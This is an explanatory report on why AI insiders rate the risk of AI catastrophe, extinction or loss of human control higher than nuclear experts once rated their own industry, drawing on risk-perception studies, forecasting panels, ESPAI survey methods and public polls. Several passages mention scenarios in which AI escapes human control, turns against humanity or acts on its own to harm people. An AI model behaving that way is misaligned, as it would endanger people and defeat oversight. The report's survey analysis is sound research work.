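# Why AI insiders may rate the risk of catastrophe higher than earlier technology experts did

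## How technology experts used to judge risk, and who counts as an AI insider

Many people who build or study artificial intelligence (AI) think it could cause a disaster as large as human extinction. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) repeatedly surveys researchers who publish at the main AI conferences. In its 2023 round, the median respondent gave a 5% chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control over the future. Specialists in earlier technologies have a reputation for seeing less risk than the public. Nuclear power became the standard example after psychologists began comparing expert and public judgments of hazards in the 1970s, because experts rated it far less risky than most lay people did.

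The older studies and the newer surveys are less comparable than they look, because they may not have measured the same thing or sampled similar people. Two possible explanations for the contrast in their results depend on that comparison. One is that AI is unusually dangerous, since even its makers fear it. The other is that the field attracts or produces unusually fearful experts.

### Thirty hazards and four groups of judges

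The best-known comparison of expert and lay judgements of risk is *Rating the Risks* (1979), by Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein, psychologists at Decision Research in Oregon. They gave four groups of Americans a list of 30 activities and technologies, including motorcycles, handguns, surgery, food colouring, vaccinations and nuclear power. Three of the groups were lay people: members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation; university students; and members of the Active Club, a community service organisation of business and professional people. The fourth group assessed risks professionally. *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk* (2009), by Wright, Bolger and Rowe, reports that participants were asked about the risk of dying from each item across US society as a whole.

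Respondents ranked the items from least to most risky. They then gave the least risky item a score of 10 and scored the others relative to it, so that a 12 meant 20% more risky and a 200 meant 20 times as risky. The researchers urged them to cross-check the scores and adjust them until they seemed right. This scale measures only how risky the items are relative to each other, so someone who thought all 30 items trivial could have given the same scores as someone who thought them all alarming.

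The League members and the students ranked nuclear power first, and the Active Club ranked it 8th. The experts ranked it 20th, according to Slovic's summary in *Perception of Risk and the Future of Nuclear Power* (1994). The experts ranked medical X-rays 7th, while the lay groups ranked them between 17th and 24th. The experts also saw more risk than the public in surgery, swimming and electric power, and much less in police work and mountain climbing.

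Slovic took the X-ray result as evidence that lay people were not simply afraid of radiation, since they worried little about it when it came from a doctor. The result cannot show whether experts were calmer about technology in general, because everyone ranked the same 30 items. An expert who moved nuclear power down the list had to move something else up.

Experts and the public also ranked environmental problems differently. Ann Bostrom, in *Risk Perceptions* (1997), describes a 1987 exercise in which experts for the US Environmental Protection Agency ranked indoor radon and workers' exposure to chemicals at the top of 31 environmental problems. In opinion polls from about the same time, the public was most concerned about chemical waste disposal and water pollution. After the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, Slovic (2012) reported in *The perception gap* that most radiation experts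 still saw less risk than the public did in nuclear power and nuclear waste, and more in X-rays and radon.

### Counting deaths, and what else lay people counted

Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein offered two reasons for the gap. The simpler one was that experts treated "risk" as another word for yearly deaths, while lay people meant something more by it. The researchers found technical estimates of annual deaths for 25 of the 30 items and compared them with the ratings. The experts' ratings correlated with the death estimates at 0.92, where 1 would be a perfect match. For the three lay groups, the correlations were between 0.50 and 0.62.

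Respondents' ratings of risk partly reflected the potential for disaster. The researchers had also asked them to estimate deaths in an average year and to give a multiplier for a disastrous one. For nuclear power, almost 40% of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths in a disastrous year, and more than a quarter expected at least 100,000. The US government's 1975 Reactor Safety Study had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, not counting later cancers, and that with 100 reactors running, the chance of such an accident in a given year was about one in two million. In *Rating the Risks*, the psychologists judged that disaster potential explained much or all of the mismatch between nuclear power's perceived risk and its death toll. It explained less about the other items, few of which could kill thousands at once.

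The other reason involved the qualities of each hazard. All four groups rated the 30 items on nine characteristics, such as whether people choose to face the risk, whether they can control it, and whether scientists understand it. Nuclear power scored at or near the bad end on nearly all of them, and the experts largely agreed with the lay groups about this. Ratings of dread and lethality, together with estimates of deaths in normal and disastrous years, predicted the League members' and students' risk judgments almost perfectly. The experts' risk judgments, however, had no relation to any of the nine characteristics.

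Ratings of many of the characteristics were correlated, so the researchers ran a factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few dimensions that underlie many ratings. Two were enough, and risk researchers now usually call them dread risk and unknown risk. A hazard is high in dread risk when people feel that it is uncontrollable, catastrophic and likely to kill those it affects. It is high in unknown risk when it is new, its effects are delayed or hard to observe, and neither the people exposed nor scientists understand it well. Nuclear power was high in both.

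An AI catastrophe of the kind insiders describe would presumably be high on both as well, but even the experts' way of judging risk could rate it as a serious danger. Expected deaths are the number of deaths in an accident multiplied by its probability. For the worst accident in the Reactor Safety Study, 3,300 deaths at one chance in two million gives about 0.002 deaths a year. Suppose instead that AI had a 1% chance of killing all eight billion people in the next century. That comes to 800,000 deaths a year on average, and a risk assessor who accepted the 1% would have to place AI among the deadliest technologies, even without feeling any dread. We therefore need to explain why so many AI insiders arrive at probabilities of 1% or more.

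### Doubts about the pattern

The expert panel in the 1979 study was small and drew from many professions. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, a review of expert judgment in safety work, repeat the original description of the panel, which mentions a lawyer, an economist, a geographer, two life scientists (one of them a biochemist), an environmental policy analyst and a hazardous materials regulator, but no reactor engineer. A comparable panel on AI would be made up of general risk analysts judging it from outside, rather than the people who train AI models.

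Rae and Alexander collect other problems that critics have raised. Demographic differences could explain the gap between the experts and the lay groups. A few items produced most of the variation. The researchers had not decided in advance which values would count as correct. The task was also ambiguous, because "risk" has several reasonable meanings. Bostrom lists some of them: the worst possible outcome, the average loss weighted by probability, or some other combination of loss and probability. Two respondents might have agreed on every fact about reactors, even if one ranked nuclear power first for its worst case and the other ranked it 20th for its average year.

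The broadest challenge came from Rowe and Wright's *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk* (2001), which reviewed the nine empirical studies then available. The review found little evidence that experts judge risk differently from the public, or more accurately. The early studies had weak methods. In the later ones, experts and laypeople differed in social and demographic traits known to go with risk judgments, such as age, gender and education. If the experts in a sample are mostly older, well-educated men, we cannot tell whether their expertise or their background lowered their ratings.

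None of the nine studies measured accuracy directly, and the experts often disagreed with one another, so they cannot all have been right. *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgements* (Wright, Bolger and Rowe, 2002) later checked insurance underwriters' and lay people's judgments of the likelihood of various causes of death against known answers. Both groups ranked the causes quite well. Although underwriters make similar judgments at work, they were only marginally better than lay people on some of the judgments.

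This criticism weakens the general claim that experts see less risk than the public, but it has less force against the narrower claim about particular technologies and the people who work with them. *Intuitive toxicology* (Neil, Malmfors and Slovic, 1992), a survey on chemicals, found large differences between toxicologists and lay people, although toxicologists' views also differed by employer. Scientists have also disagreed about nuclear power. Bostrom cites survey work in which life scientists rated nuclear power and radioactive waste as riskier than other scientists did, and university scientists saw more risk than those who worked as business consultants.

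In *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication* (2006), the Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg argued that experts perceive most risks much as the public does, in both level and structure, but judge the risks they are responsible for managing to be drastically smaller than the public does. If this exception holds generally, the staff of AI companies should be among the least alarmed people, since they manage the technology. This is a more specific prediction than any from the 1979 rankings, which makes the alarm within those companies more surprising. Sjöberg also thought that dread and novelty explain far less of the public's reaction than Slovic's school supposed, so even people who accept that there is a gap between experts and the public on nuclear risk still dispute the reasons for it.

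A low rating from experts does not prove that a risk is low. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, described several tests in which specialists were overconfident. Professional mechanics with about 15 years of experience looked at a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start. The researchers had removed whole branches of the diagram, and the mechanics were almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people. Seven internationally known engineers predicted the height at which an embankment would make its clay foundation fail, each giving a range that should have had a 50% chance of containing the answer. None of the seven ranges contained it. A committee that reviewed the Reactor Safety Study was likewise certain that the study understated its margins of error. Slovic and colleagues declined to say whether the public or the experts had the better estimate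 of the risk from nuclear power. This report therefore uses the nuclear experts as a point of comparison, not as a standard of accuracy for judging AI researchers.

### Who counts as an AI insider, and what counts as a catastrophe

In this report, an AI insider is anyone who builds or professionally studies advanced AI. Insiders have very different jobs, and their opinions differ enough that a survey figure for "AI experts" means little without knowing who answered.

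Published AI researchers are people whose work has appeared in the main AI conferences and journals. Most of them do not work on catastrophic risk; a typical one might improve image recognition or make training cheaper. AI safety specialists work mainly on reducing severe risks from advanced AI, through technical research or policy. Lab staff work at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A safety researcher at OpenAI who publishes at conferences belongs to all three groups, so a survey of any of them might include that person.

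Lab staff most closely match the experts in Sjöberg's exception. Safety specialists also have some responsibility for managing the risk, but their work is mostly looking for ways things could go wrong, which was not true of most people who ran reactors. Published AI researchers resemble the wider scientific community around a technology, because they know the methods but often don't work directly on the most advanced systems.

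The bad outcome needs to be defined as carefully as the group. In the forecasting studies that later sections draw on, a global catastrophe means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Some other surveys set a lower threshold, which should lead the same person to give a higher probability. Extinction or disempowerment means human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. The two categories only partly overlap. An engineered pandemic that killed a billion people would be a global catastrophe, but it might leave humanity in control of its future. Humanity could also lose control permanently without anyone being killed.

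In conversation, many insiders use "p(doom)", short for "probability of doom", to mean a person's estimate of how likely AI is to cause extinction or a comparable disaster. They have no standard definition of which disaster counts or by when, so two researchers who both say 10% may disagree widely if one means extinction by 2050 and the other means any permanent loss of control, at any date.

### Probability, worry, acceptability and attitude

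Even with the group and the event settled, people can express alarm in at least four ways that commentators tend to run together.

People's estimates of the probability of catastrophe don't always match how much they worry about it. The estimate is a belief about the world, which events could in principle show to be too high or too low, while worry is a feeling, or a report of one. A researcher might put extinction at 5% and seldom think about it, because the danger seems far off or their daily work doesn't involve it. Another might put it at 0.1% and worry about it a lot because so much is at stake. A survey of how concerned people are therefore doesn't measure the probabilities they assign, and experts and the public may differ on one measure but not the other.

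People also weigh benefits, alternatives and trust when they judge whether a risk is acceptable. Slovic and colleagues describe opponents of nuclear power who thought its risks unacceptably great, but who also thought its benefits quite low because they believed other sources of energy would do. Slovic cites the engineer Chauncey Starr's view that accepting a risk depends more on confidence in the people managing it than on numerical estimates. Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a thousand could therefore call for a halt, while an AI researcher who puts it at 5% could favour going ahead, in the hope of large medical benefits or in the belief that less careful developers would otherwise build the technology first.

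People's general liking or distaste for a technology may influence all their other answers about it. For nuclear power, the different measures of opinion tended to agree, as opponents expected terrible accidents, felt dread, saw few benefits and disliked the industry. Among AI insiders the measures often disagree. Someone who loves the technology and works on it every day may also give a high probability that it ends in disaster, so it matters which measure a study used. The 1979 ratings were ratios of perceived risk of death across 30 hazards, while a p(doom) is an absolute probability of a single extreme event. Because these are different quantities, comparing them can't show that experts have switched from calm to alarm, at least until researchers have asked insiders and the public the same question about AI in a survey.

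If a real difference remains after such checks, several explanations could account for it:

- AI has no operating record, meaning no long experience of running the most advanced systems and seeing how they fail, so specialists lack the accident statistics that might have brought their estimates down.
- Insiders may know something that others do not, from their technical understanding or from what they see in unreleased systems.
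- People who already feared AI may have entered the field in order to make it safer, whereas nuclear engineers may have chosen theirs partly because they thought it safe.
- Worry may spread within research communities, as members take their estimates from colleagues, friends and admired figures.
- Cultural values that once went with confidence in technology may combine differently among AI researchers, so that enthusiasm for the technology and fear of it sit together.
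- Alarm may serve the AI industry, if talk of immense danger makes its products look powerful or helps established companies to shape regulation.

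## Are AI insiders more alarmed than the public?

The answer depends on which insiders, which outcome and what kind of question we consider. AI experts think a serious AI accident is more likely than the public does, but they view AI more favourably overall. Most Americans also give alarming answers about extinction, but pollsters have usually asked them for an opinion, while researchers have asked insiders for a numerical estimate.

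### A serious accident by 2050

The most direct comparison comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) repeatedly asks the same questions of AI experts, members of the US public and superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate short-range forecasts. The experts include computer scientists, AI company employees, economists and policy specialists, so their median is not a separate estimate for published AI researchers, AI safety specialists or lab staff.

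The panel has about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Many of the lay members had been unusually engaged participants in earlier research. The institute weights their answers to match the US population, but weighting can't correct for differences between engaged participants and people who have never thought about the subject.

In the panel's ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the institute asked how likely an AI-driven event was to kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave 62% and the median superforecaster 70%, while the public's figure was 35%.

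On this question the experts were clearly more alarmed than the public, which reverses the 1979 rankings for nuclear power. But this is weak evidence that insiders know something frightening, because the superforecasters, who are not AI specialists, gave an even higher figure. The threshold is also low, since one airliner crash can kill more than 50 people and the forecast covered almost 25 years. Someone who expects companies and governments to put AI into power grids, hospitals and weapons could reach 62% just by assuming that it will fail as often as other complicated systems do.

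The causes that forecasters expected fit this reading. The most common were errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure and cyberattacks. Autonomous or AI-assisted military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon. Both experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that such an event, if it happens at all, happens by 2035, and a 25% chance that it happens by 2031. Multiplying the experts' medians gives about a 31% chance by 2035, though this is only a rough guide.

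### A global catastrophe by 2100

LEAP also asked about a disaster much closer to what insiders mean by p(doom). Panel members estimated the probability that AI would directly cause a global catastrophe, which at today's population means more than 800 million deaths within five years.

The experts made separate estimates for different rates of AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. Under slow progress, the median expert put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. Under rapid progress, the figures were 1%, 5% and 10%.

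The Forecasting Research Institute describes this as a roughly fivefold increase in risk. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold. Optimistic and pessimistic forecasters both said the risk rises because faster progress leaves policymakers and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would ever kill a tenth of humanity, since some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first.

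These figures are all conditional on particular scenarios. An expert's overall probability also depends on how likely they think each scenario is, so neither the 2% nor the 10% is the median expert's p(doom).

The institute also asked about a global catastrophe from any cause. Under rapid progress, the median expert put the risk at 15% by 2100, compared with 10% for a catastrophe caused by AI. The institute then calculated how much of each respondent's total risk came from AI. The median expert's share was 67% under rapid progress and about 30% under slow progress, so an expert who expects slow progress may see AI as one danger among several. Forecasters who attributed a high share to AI argued that it is becoming so involved in every possible cause of catastrophe that a disaster without it is hard to imagine. Someone who reasons this way might count a pandemic that terrorists engineered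 with AI's help as an AI catastrophe, and so could give a high estimate without fearing that machines will take control.

The institute's summary gives the catastrophe medians for experts only, and the accident question is a poor guide to how the public would have answered the catastrophe question, because the order of the groups can change with the size of the disaster. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, the median superforecaster put the chance of an AI catastrophe by the end of the century at 2.1%, while AI experts put it at 12%, according to Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?*. Although the panels and years differ, superforecasters gave higher estimates than the experts for an event that might kill 50 people and far lower ones for an event that would kill a tenth of humanity.

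The experts also expected faster progress to worsen harms far less severe than mass death. Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI were nearly $21 billion in 2025. For 2031, the median expert forecast $46 billion under slow progress and $70 billion under rapid progress. Under rapid progress, the median expert also gave a roughly 25% chance that two of eight large democracies, including the United States, Germany and India, would become authoritarian by 2040. Without assuming any particular pace of AI progress, experts and superforecasters expected the number of authoritarian states among the ten largest economies to stay about the same. Much of the experts' alarm is thus about what very capable AI would do if it arrived soon. Two people who agree about those dangers can still give very different overall probabilities because they disagree about how fast AI will progress.

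### Experts who see less risk and more benefit

The older pattern returns when researchers ask about AI's effects in general. *Misalignments in AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) compared 119 academic AI experts with 1,110 members of the public. The researchers, at RWTH Aachen University in Germany, wrote 71 short scenarios about what AI might do or become. In some, AI creates many jobs or promotes innovation, and in a more speculative one, it considers humans a threat.

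Each participant used six-point scales to rate 15 randomly chosen scenarios on how likely they were in the next ten years, how risky they were for the participant personally, how useful they were, and how positive or negative they would be overall. The researchers also asked about the risk to society, but left those answers out of the analysis because they closely tracked the answers about personal risk.

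Compared with the public, the experts thought the scenarios were more likely, less risky and more beneficial, and felt more favourable towards them. In their overall judgments, the public gave risk half as much weight as benefit, while the experts gave it a third as much. An expert and a lay person who agreed about how risky and how useful a scenario was would therefore still tend to disagree about whether to welcome it.

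This looks much like the results for nuclear power and nanotechnology. Brauner and colleagues cite a 2007 study of 46 nanotechnology experts and 375 lay people, in which the public again saw more risk.

Ratings like these are little help in judging how worried experts are about extinction, however. Suppose a participant gives a risk of 2 out of 6 to 14 scenarios, and the maximum of 6 to one in which AI turns against humanity. Their average is still below 2.3. The scale also stops at 6, so a participant who has already given a 6 to mass unemployment can't rate human extinction any higher. An AI researcher with a p(doom) of 10% could easily appear calm in this study's results.

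The Pew Research Center found a similar gap in the United States, in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In 2024 Pew surveyed 5,410 adults and 1,013 AI experts drawn from authors and presenters at AI conferences. Of the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the adults. About 47% of the experts and 11% of the adults were more excited than concerned about AI, while 15% of the experts and 51% of the adults were more concerned than excited.

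Pew's experts are fairly similar to the published AI researchers who gave a median 5% chance of extinction or disempowerment in ESPAI. Both results can be true of the same people, because a researcher who sees a 95% chance of great benefits from AI and a 5% chance of disaster could honestly tell Pew that the effect will probably be positive. Pew asked what outcome people expect, whereas a p(doom) is the probability they give to a disaster that most of them don't expect.

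Published AI researchers also don't seem to think about extinction very much. A University College London team asked more than 4,000 researchers what worried them most about AI. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* concludes that an existential threat was not their main concern.

### What Americans tell pollsters about extinction

In October 2025, YouGov polled 1,770 US adults for Yahoo News on how likely AI was to destroy humanity. The SmarterArticles blog post *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 53% chose "somewhat" or "very" likely. Sixty-three percent thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control.

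Several more polls followed a burst of warnings from insiders in September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and publicly accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone.

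Between 13 and 15 September, the polling firm Public First asked 2,064 US adults for Politico about the risk that advanced AI will someday destroy humanity. It found that 17% thought this almost certain, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, a total of 63%. The rise from 53% to 63% doesn't prove that the warnings changed people's minds, although SmarterArticles treats it as proof. The questions were different, and people can see a moderate risk of something they don't think is likely.

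CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that in another poll that autumn, most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. The same respondents were optimistic about what AI would do for science. In October, the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. According to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), about 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

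Neither of these policy answers implies a particular probability of catastrophe. About as many people in the AP-NORC poll wanted the government to protect workers as wanted it to keep AI under control. One respondent, a truck driver in Minnesota, told reporters that the biggest concern was losing jobs to self-driving trucks. Someone who fears only for their job and someone who fears for humanity would both tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast.

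Americans who call extinction likely may not hold the belief very firmly either. SmarterArticles points out that in the YouGov survey 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful, and that few people anywhere protest about AI. A march in London in February 2026 attracted only about 300 people, though PauseAI, a campaign group that helped organise it, called it the largest protest ever specifically about AI safety. The post also notes that AI was not among the 16 national worries in a Gallup survey of March 2026, but this is weaker evidence because Gallup had chosen the list, so respondents could not say how much AI worried them.

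### Why 53% "likely" is not a 53% probability

YouGov's 53% is the share of people who chose particular phrases, while ESPAI's 5% is the median probability that published AI researchers gave. The two figures therefore don't show that the public is ten times as alarmed as the researchers.

You can't tell from the share of people who call a catastrophe "somewhat likely" what probability they assign to it. Suppose YouGov polls 100 people, and 53 say AI is "somewhat likely" to destroy humanity while the other 47 think there is no chance. YouGov would report 53% whether those 53 people put the chance at 10% or at 60%, but the median probability would be 10% in the first case and 60% in the second.

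The Public First poll has the same problem, but we can tell that its middle respondent chose "moderate risk", since 37% chose something stronger and 37% chose something weaker or gave no view. A published AI researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% might well choose "moderate" too, or something stronger.

We can say a little more if we assume that "likely" means a probability above 50%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that ESPAI's respondents gave a mean of 16.2%. If a third of them had answered 50% or more, the mean would have been at least 16.7%, even if everyone else had answered zero. So fewer than a third could have thought the outcome likely, even though the question covered permanent loss of human control as well as extinction. More than half of YouGov's respondents called the destruction of humanity likely. If most of them also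 meant more than 50%, the public was more alarmed than published AI researchers. If many of them meant something like 10%, the difference could be small or even reversed.

Asking lay people for a number avoids this problem. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes an attempt to do this with an audience at Harvard University, which answered a question adapted from ESPAI. Before the event, the mean answer was 50.5%, and the median fell in the band from 40% to 60%. These people had chosen to attend an event about AI risk, so their answers can't be taken to represent the public's. The paper also notes that its question included an extra phrase about AI advancing "unimpeded", that the audience chose from bands while ESPAI's researchers wrote their own numbers, and that AI had advanced for more than two years since ESPAI. Even so, the result shows that a group not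 selected for publishing AI research can give far higher numbers than the researchers did.

### The contrast that remains

The highest recent public estimates came from individual current and former lab staff. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several. Hubinger put the chance of extinction within the next decade at more than 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put it at about 50%, without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years unless governments regulated AI or companies agreed to slow down.

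These people volunteered their statements at a time when journalists were looking for such statements. A colleague who puts the risk at one in a thousand has less reason to announce it, so we can't treat the three as typical of lab staff or compare them with a survey median. They do count against a strict version of Sjöberg's rule that experts play down the risks they manage, because Hubinger's job is to manage this risk.

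The results do not form a single ranking from calm to alarmed:

| Group | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts, superforecasters and US public (LEAP, 2026) | Probability of an AI event by 2050 with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | Medians of 62%, 70% and 35% |
| AI experts (LEAP, 2026) | Probability of an AI-caused global catastrophe by 2100 | Median of 2% under slow progress, 10% under rapid progress |
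| Published AI researchers (ESPAI, 2023) | Probability of extinction or disempowerment from AI | Median of 5%, mean of 16.2% |
| Audience at a Harvard event | Probability of extinction or disempowerment from AI, with slightly different wording | Mean of 50.5% |
| Academic AI experts and the public (Brauner and colleagues) | Risk and benefit of 71 AI scenarios | Experts saw less risk and more benefit |
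| US AI experts and US adults (Pew, 2024) | Will AI have a positive effect on the country over 20 years? | 56% and 17% said yes |
| US adults (YouGov, 2025) | How likely is AI to destroy humanity? | 53% said somewhat or very likely |
| US adults (Public First, 2026) | How great is the risk that AI will destroy humanity? | 63% said at least moderate |
| US adults (AP-NORC, 2026) | Is AI developing too fast? | 64% said yes |

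This evidence doesn't show that AI insiders fear extinction more than the public does. The clearest evidence that experts are more alarmed than the public concerns accidents that could kill as few as 50 people, and superforecasters share that alarm. Experts are more optimistic than the public about AI's general effects, as experts were about nuclear power.

AI insiders give the very worst outcomes much higher probabilities than nuclear experts did, and that difference needs explaining. The Reactor Safety Study put its worst credible accident, with 3,300 prompt deaths, at about one chance in ten million a year for 100 reactors. The median LEAP expert's lower figure, 2% by 2100 under slow progress, comes to about one chance in 3,700 a year if spread evenly. That is about 2,700 times as high, for an event that would kill over 200,000 times as many people. The reactor analysts calculated their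 number from the failure rates of parts, while LEAP's experts relied on judgment, so the ratio may partly reflect the difference in method. Still, many AI experts who are enthusiastic about their technology see at least a 1% chance that it will kill a tenth of humanity, whereas reactor specialists did not usually expect this of their own industry.

The people who make such estimates also differ among themselves, though by less. In the 2022 tournament, AI experts put the probability of a global AI catastrophe at almost six times the superforecasters' figure. Some lab staff now put the probability of extinction at many times the median estimate among published AI researchers.

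## How sampling and question wording shape the survey figures

In January 2024 many news outlets reported that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. The figure came from the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) and is the main evidence of alarm among published AI researchers. Some of that apparent alarm may come from how the survey was done. Researchers who thought the subject silly may have ignored the invitation, and those who answered might have given very different numbers if the questions had been worded differently.

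### How ESPAI arrived at 5%

Katja Grace leads the survey at AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) collected about 21,800 names from work published in 2022 at five large AI conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. They found email addresses for 20,066 people, and 18,459 of the addresses worked. In October 2023, 2,778 people answered, or 15% of those with working addresses.

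The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. The team first tried it on two small groups and offered only one of them $50 or an equivalent donation to charity. Many more people in that group replied, so the team extended the offer to everyone. The team also sent at least four reminders. The survey took about 16 minutes.

To keep the survey short, the team gave each respondent a random selection of the questions. Only 1,321 people answered the main question about extinction because the others weren't asked it. Nearly all respondents answered two questions about outcomes as bad as extinction.

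All respondents answered the same first question. They were asked to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median probability for the worst outcome was 5% and the mean was 9%.

For the second, each respondent got one of three versions at random. All three asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but they gave different causes and deadlines:

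| Cause | Deadline | Answers | Median | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances" | None | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | None | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| "future AI advances" | "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 41% |

Researchers usually cite the version in the first row. Its mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. That is over three times the median because a minority of respondents gave very high probabilities.

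The median in the second row is twice that in the first, though it should be no higher, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction or disempowerment. But the answers differed less than the medians did. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few more respondents choose 10%, and the well-known 5% was itself close to making that jump. The shares who gave at least 10% differed by only four percentage points, which could easily be chance.

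The answer format also mattered. The mean probability for the worst outcome was 9% when people divided 100% among five outcomes, but the mean was 16.2% when they gave a single probability for extinction or disempowerment. The second group was a random subset of the first, so a difference between the people can't explain this. Perhaps respondents gave the worst outcome less when they also had to assign probabilities to four others.

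The median for the "extremely bad" outcome was also 5% in 2016 and 2022. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 but does not appear to have published the results. In July 2025 Grace told AlexChalk that the results should be out soon (*AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, 2025). The latest ESPAI figures are therefore three years old.

### The 85% who did not answer

A response rate of 15% leaves a lot of room for error. Suppose AI Impacts invites 1,000 researchers, 150 answer, and half of those, 75 people, put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 5% or more. If none of the other 850 would have given 5% or more, the true share among all 1,000 is 7.5%. If all of them would have, it is 92.5%. We can't narrow this range without further assumptions. Inviting more people wouldn't narrow it if 85% of them still didn't respond.

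Some of these possibilities are more believable than others. For the true share to be 25%, worried researchers would have to be three times as likely to answer as the rest. In that case, 250 of the 1,000 researchers would be worried, and the 75 of them who answered would represent a response rate of 30%, compared with 10% among the other 750.

Grace and colleagues looked for such differences by comparing public information about 369 people who answered and 589 who did not. The largest gap was for people working in industry, who were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. Women were 66% as common, and researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average. None of these differences comes close to a factor of three, and the groups' opinions were fairly similar. For instance, the median was 5% in both industry and academia. People whose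 first degree was from Asia gave a median of 10% and were less likely to respond, so their underrepresentation would have made the results less alarming.

There is also little sign that people left when they saw questions about extinction. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that about 95% of people who answered any question finished the survey, and that on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it. Even if everyone who dropped out or skipped the extinction question had been among the least worried, the median answer would still have been 5%.

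The best evidence against a large bias comes from respondents who had hardly thought about the subject. The team asked respondents how much they had previously thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who answered "very little" (for example, "I can't remember thinking about this") or "a little" (it had come up in conversation a few times), the median estimate for extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as for all respondents. The median was 9% among those who answered "a lot" or "a great deal", but only about a tenth of respondents chose "a great deal". AI safety specialists presumably gave that answer, so they were too few to have produced the overall 5% by themselves.

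This also weakens the 5% figure as expert testimony. If researchers who can't remember thinking about the subject give the same figure as everyone else, that figure probably doesn't come from special knowledge of the danger.

The comparison can't rule out nonresponse bias, however, because everyone in it chose to answer. A researcher who thinks all forecasts about "the future of AI progress" are worthless could have deleted the invitation without knowing it led to a question about extinction. Such researchers might have given lower probabilities than respondents who had thought just as little about AI risk but were willing to guess.

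### Researchers who refused or regretted it

Some researchers declined to take the survey because of their opinions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined after reading the questions. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* (2024), that many were asked from the perspective of people who expect AI to bring doom. Some asked respondents to assume that machines would eventually outperform humans at everything, which not every AI researcher accepts. Dietterich also doubted that most respondents had carried out a careful risk analysis.

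Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it because it asked about extinction without saying how AI would cause it. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, was invited but does not usually answer strangers who ask for more work. She objected that the team had left out the main AI ethics conferences, and suspected that junior researchers were more likely to reply.

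Scientific American also reported complaints about the funding of AI Impacts, which has received money from organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and often treats AI as a threat to human survival. Grace replied that at least one survey should find out whether most AI researchers see an existential risk, and that AI Impacts staff hold more varied views than outsiders think. Grace has also written at length about arguments against expecting AI to cause extinction. In its FAQ, AI Impacts adds that it can easily find funding for such work and so has little reason to please any particular funder.

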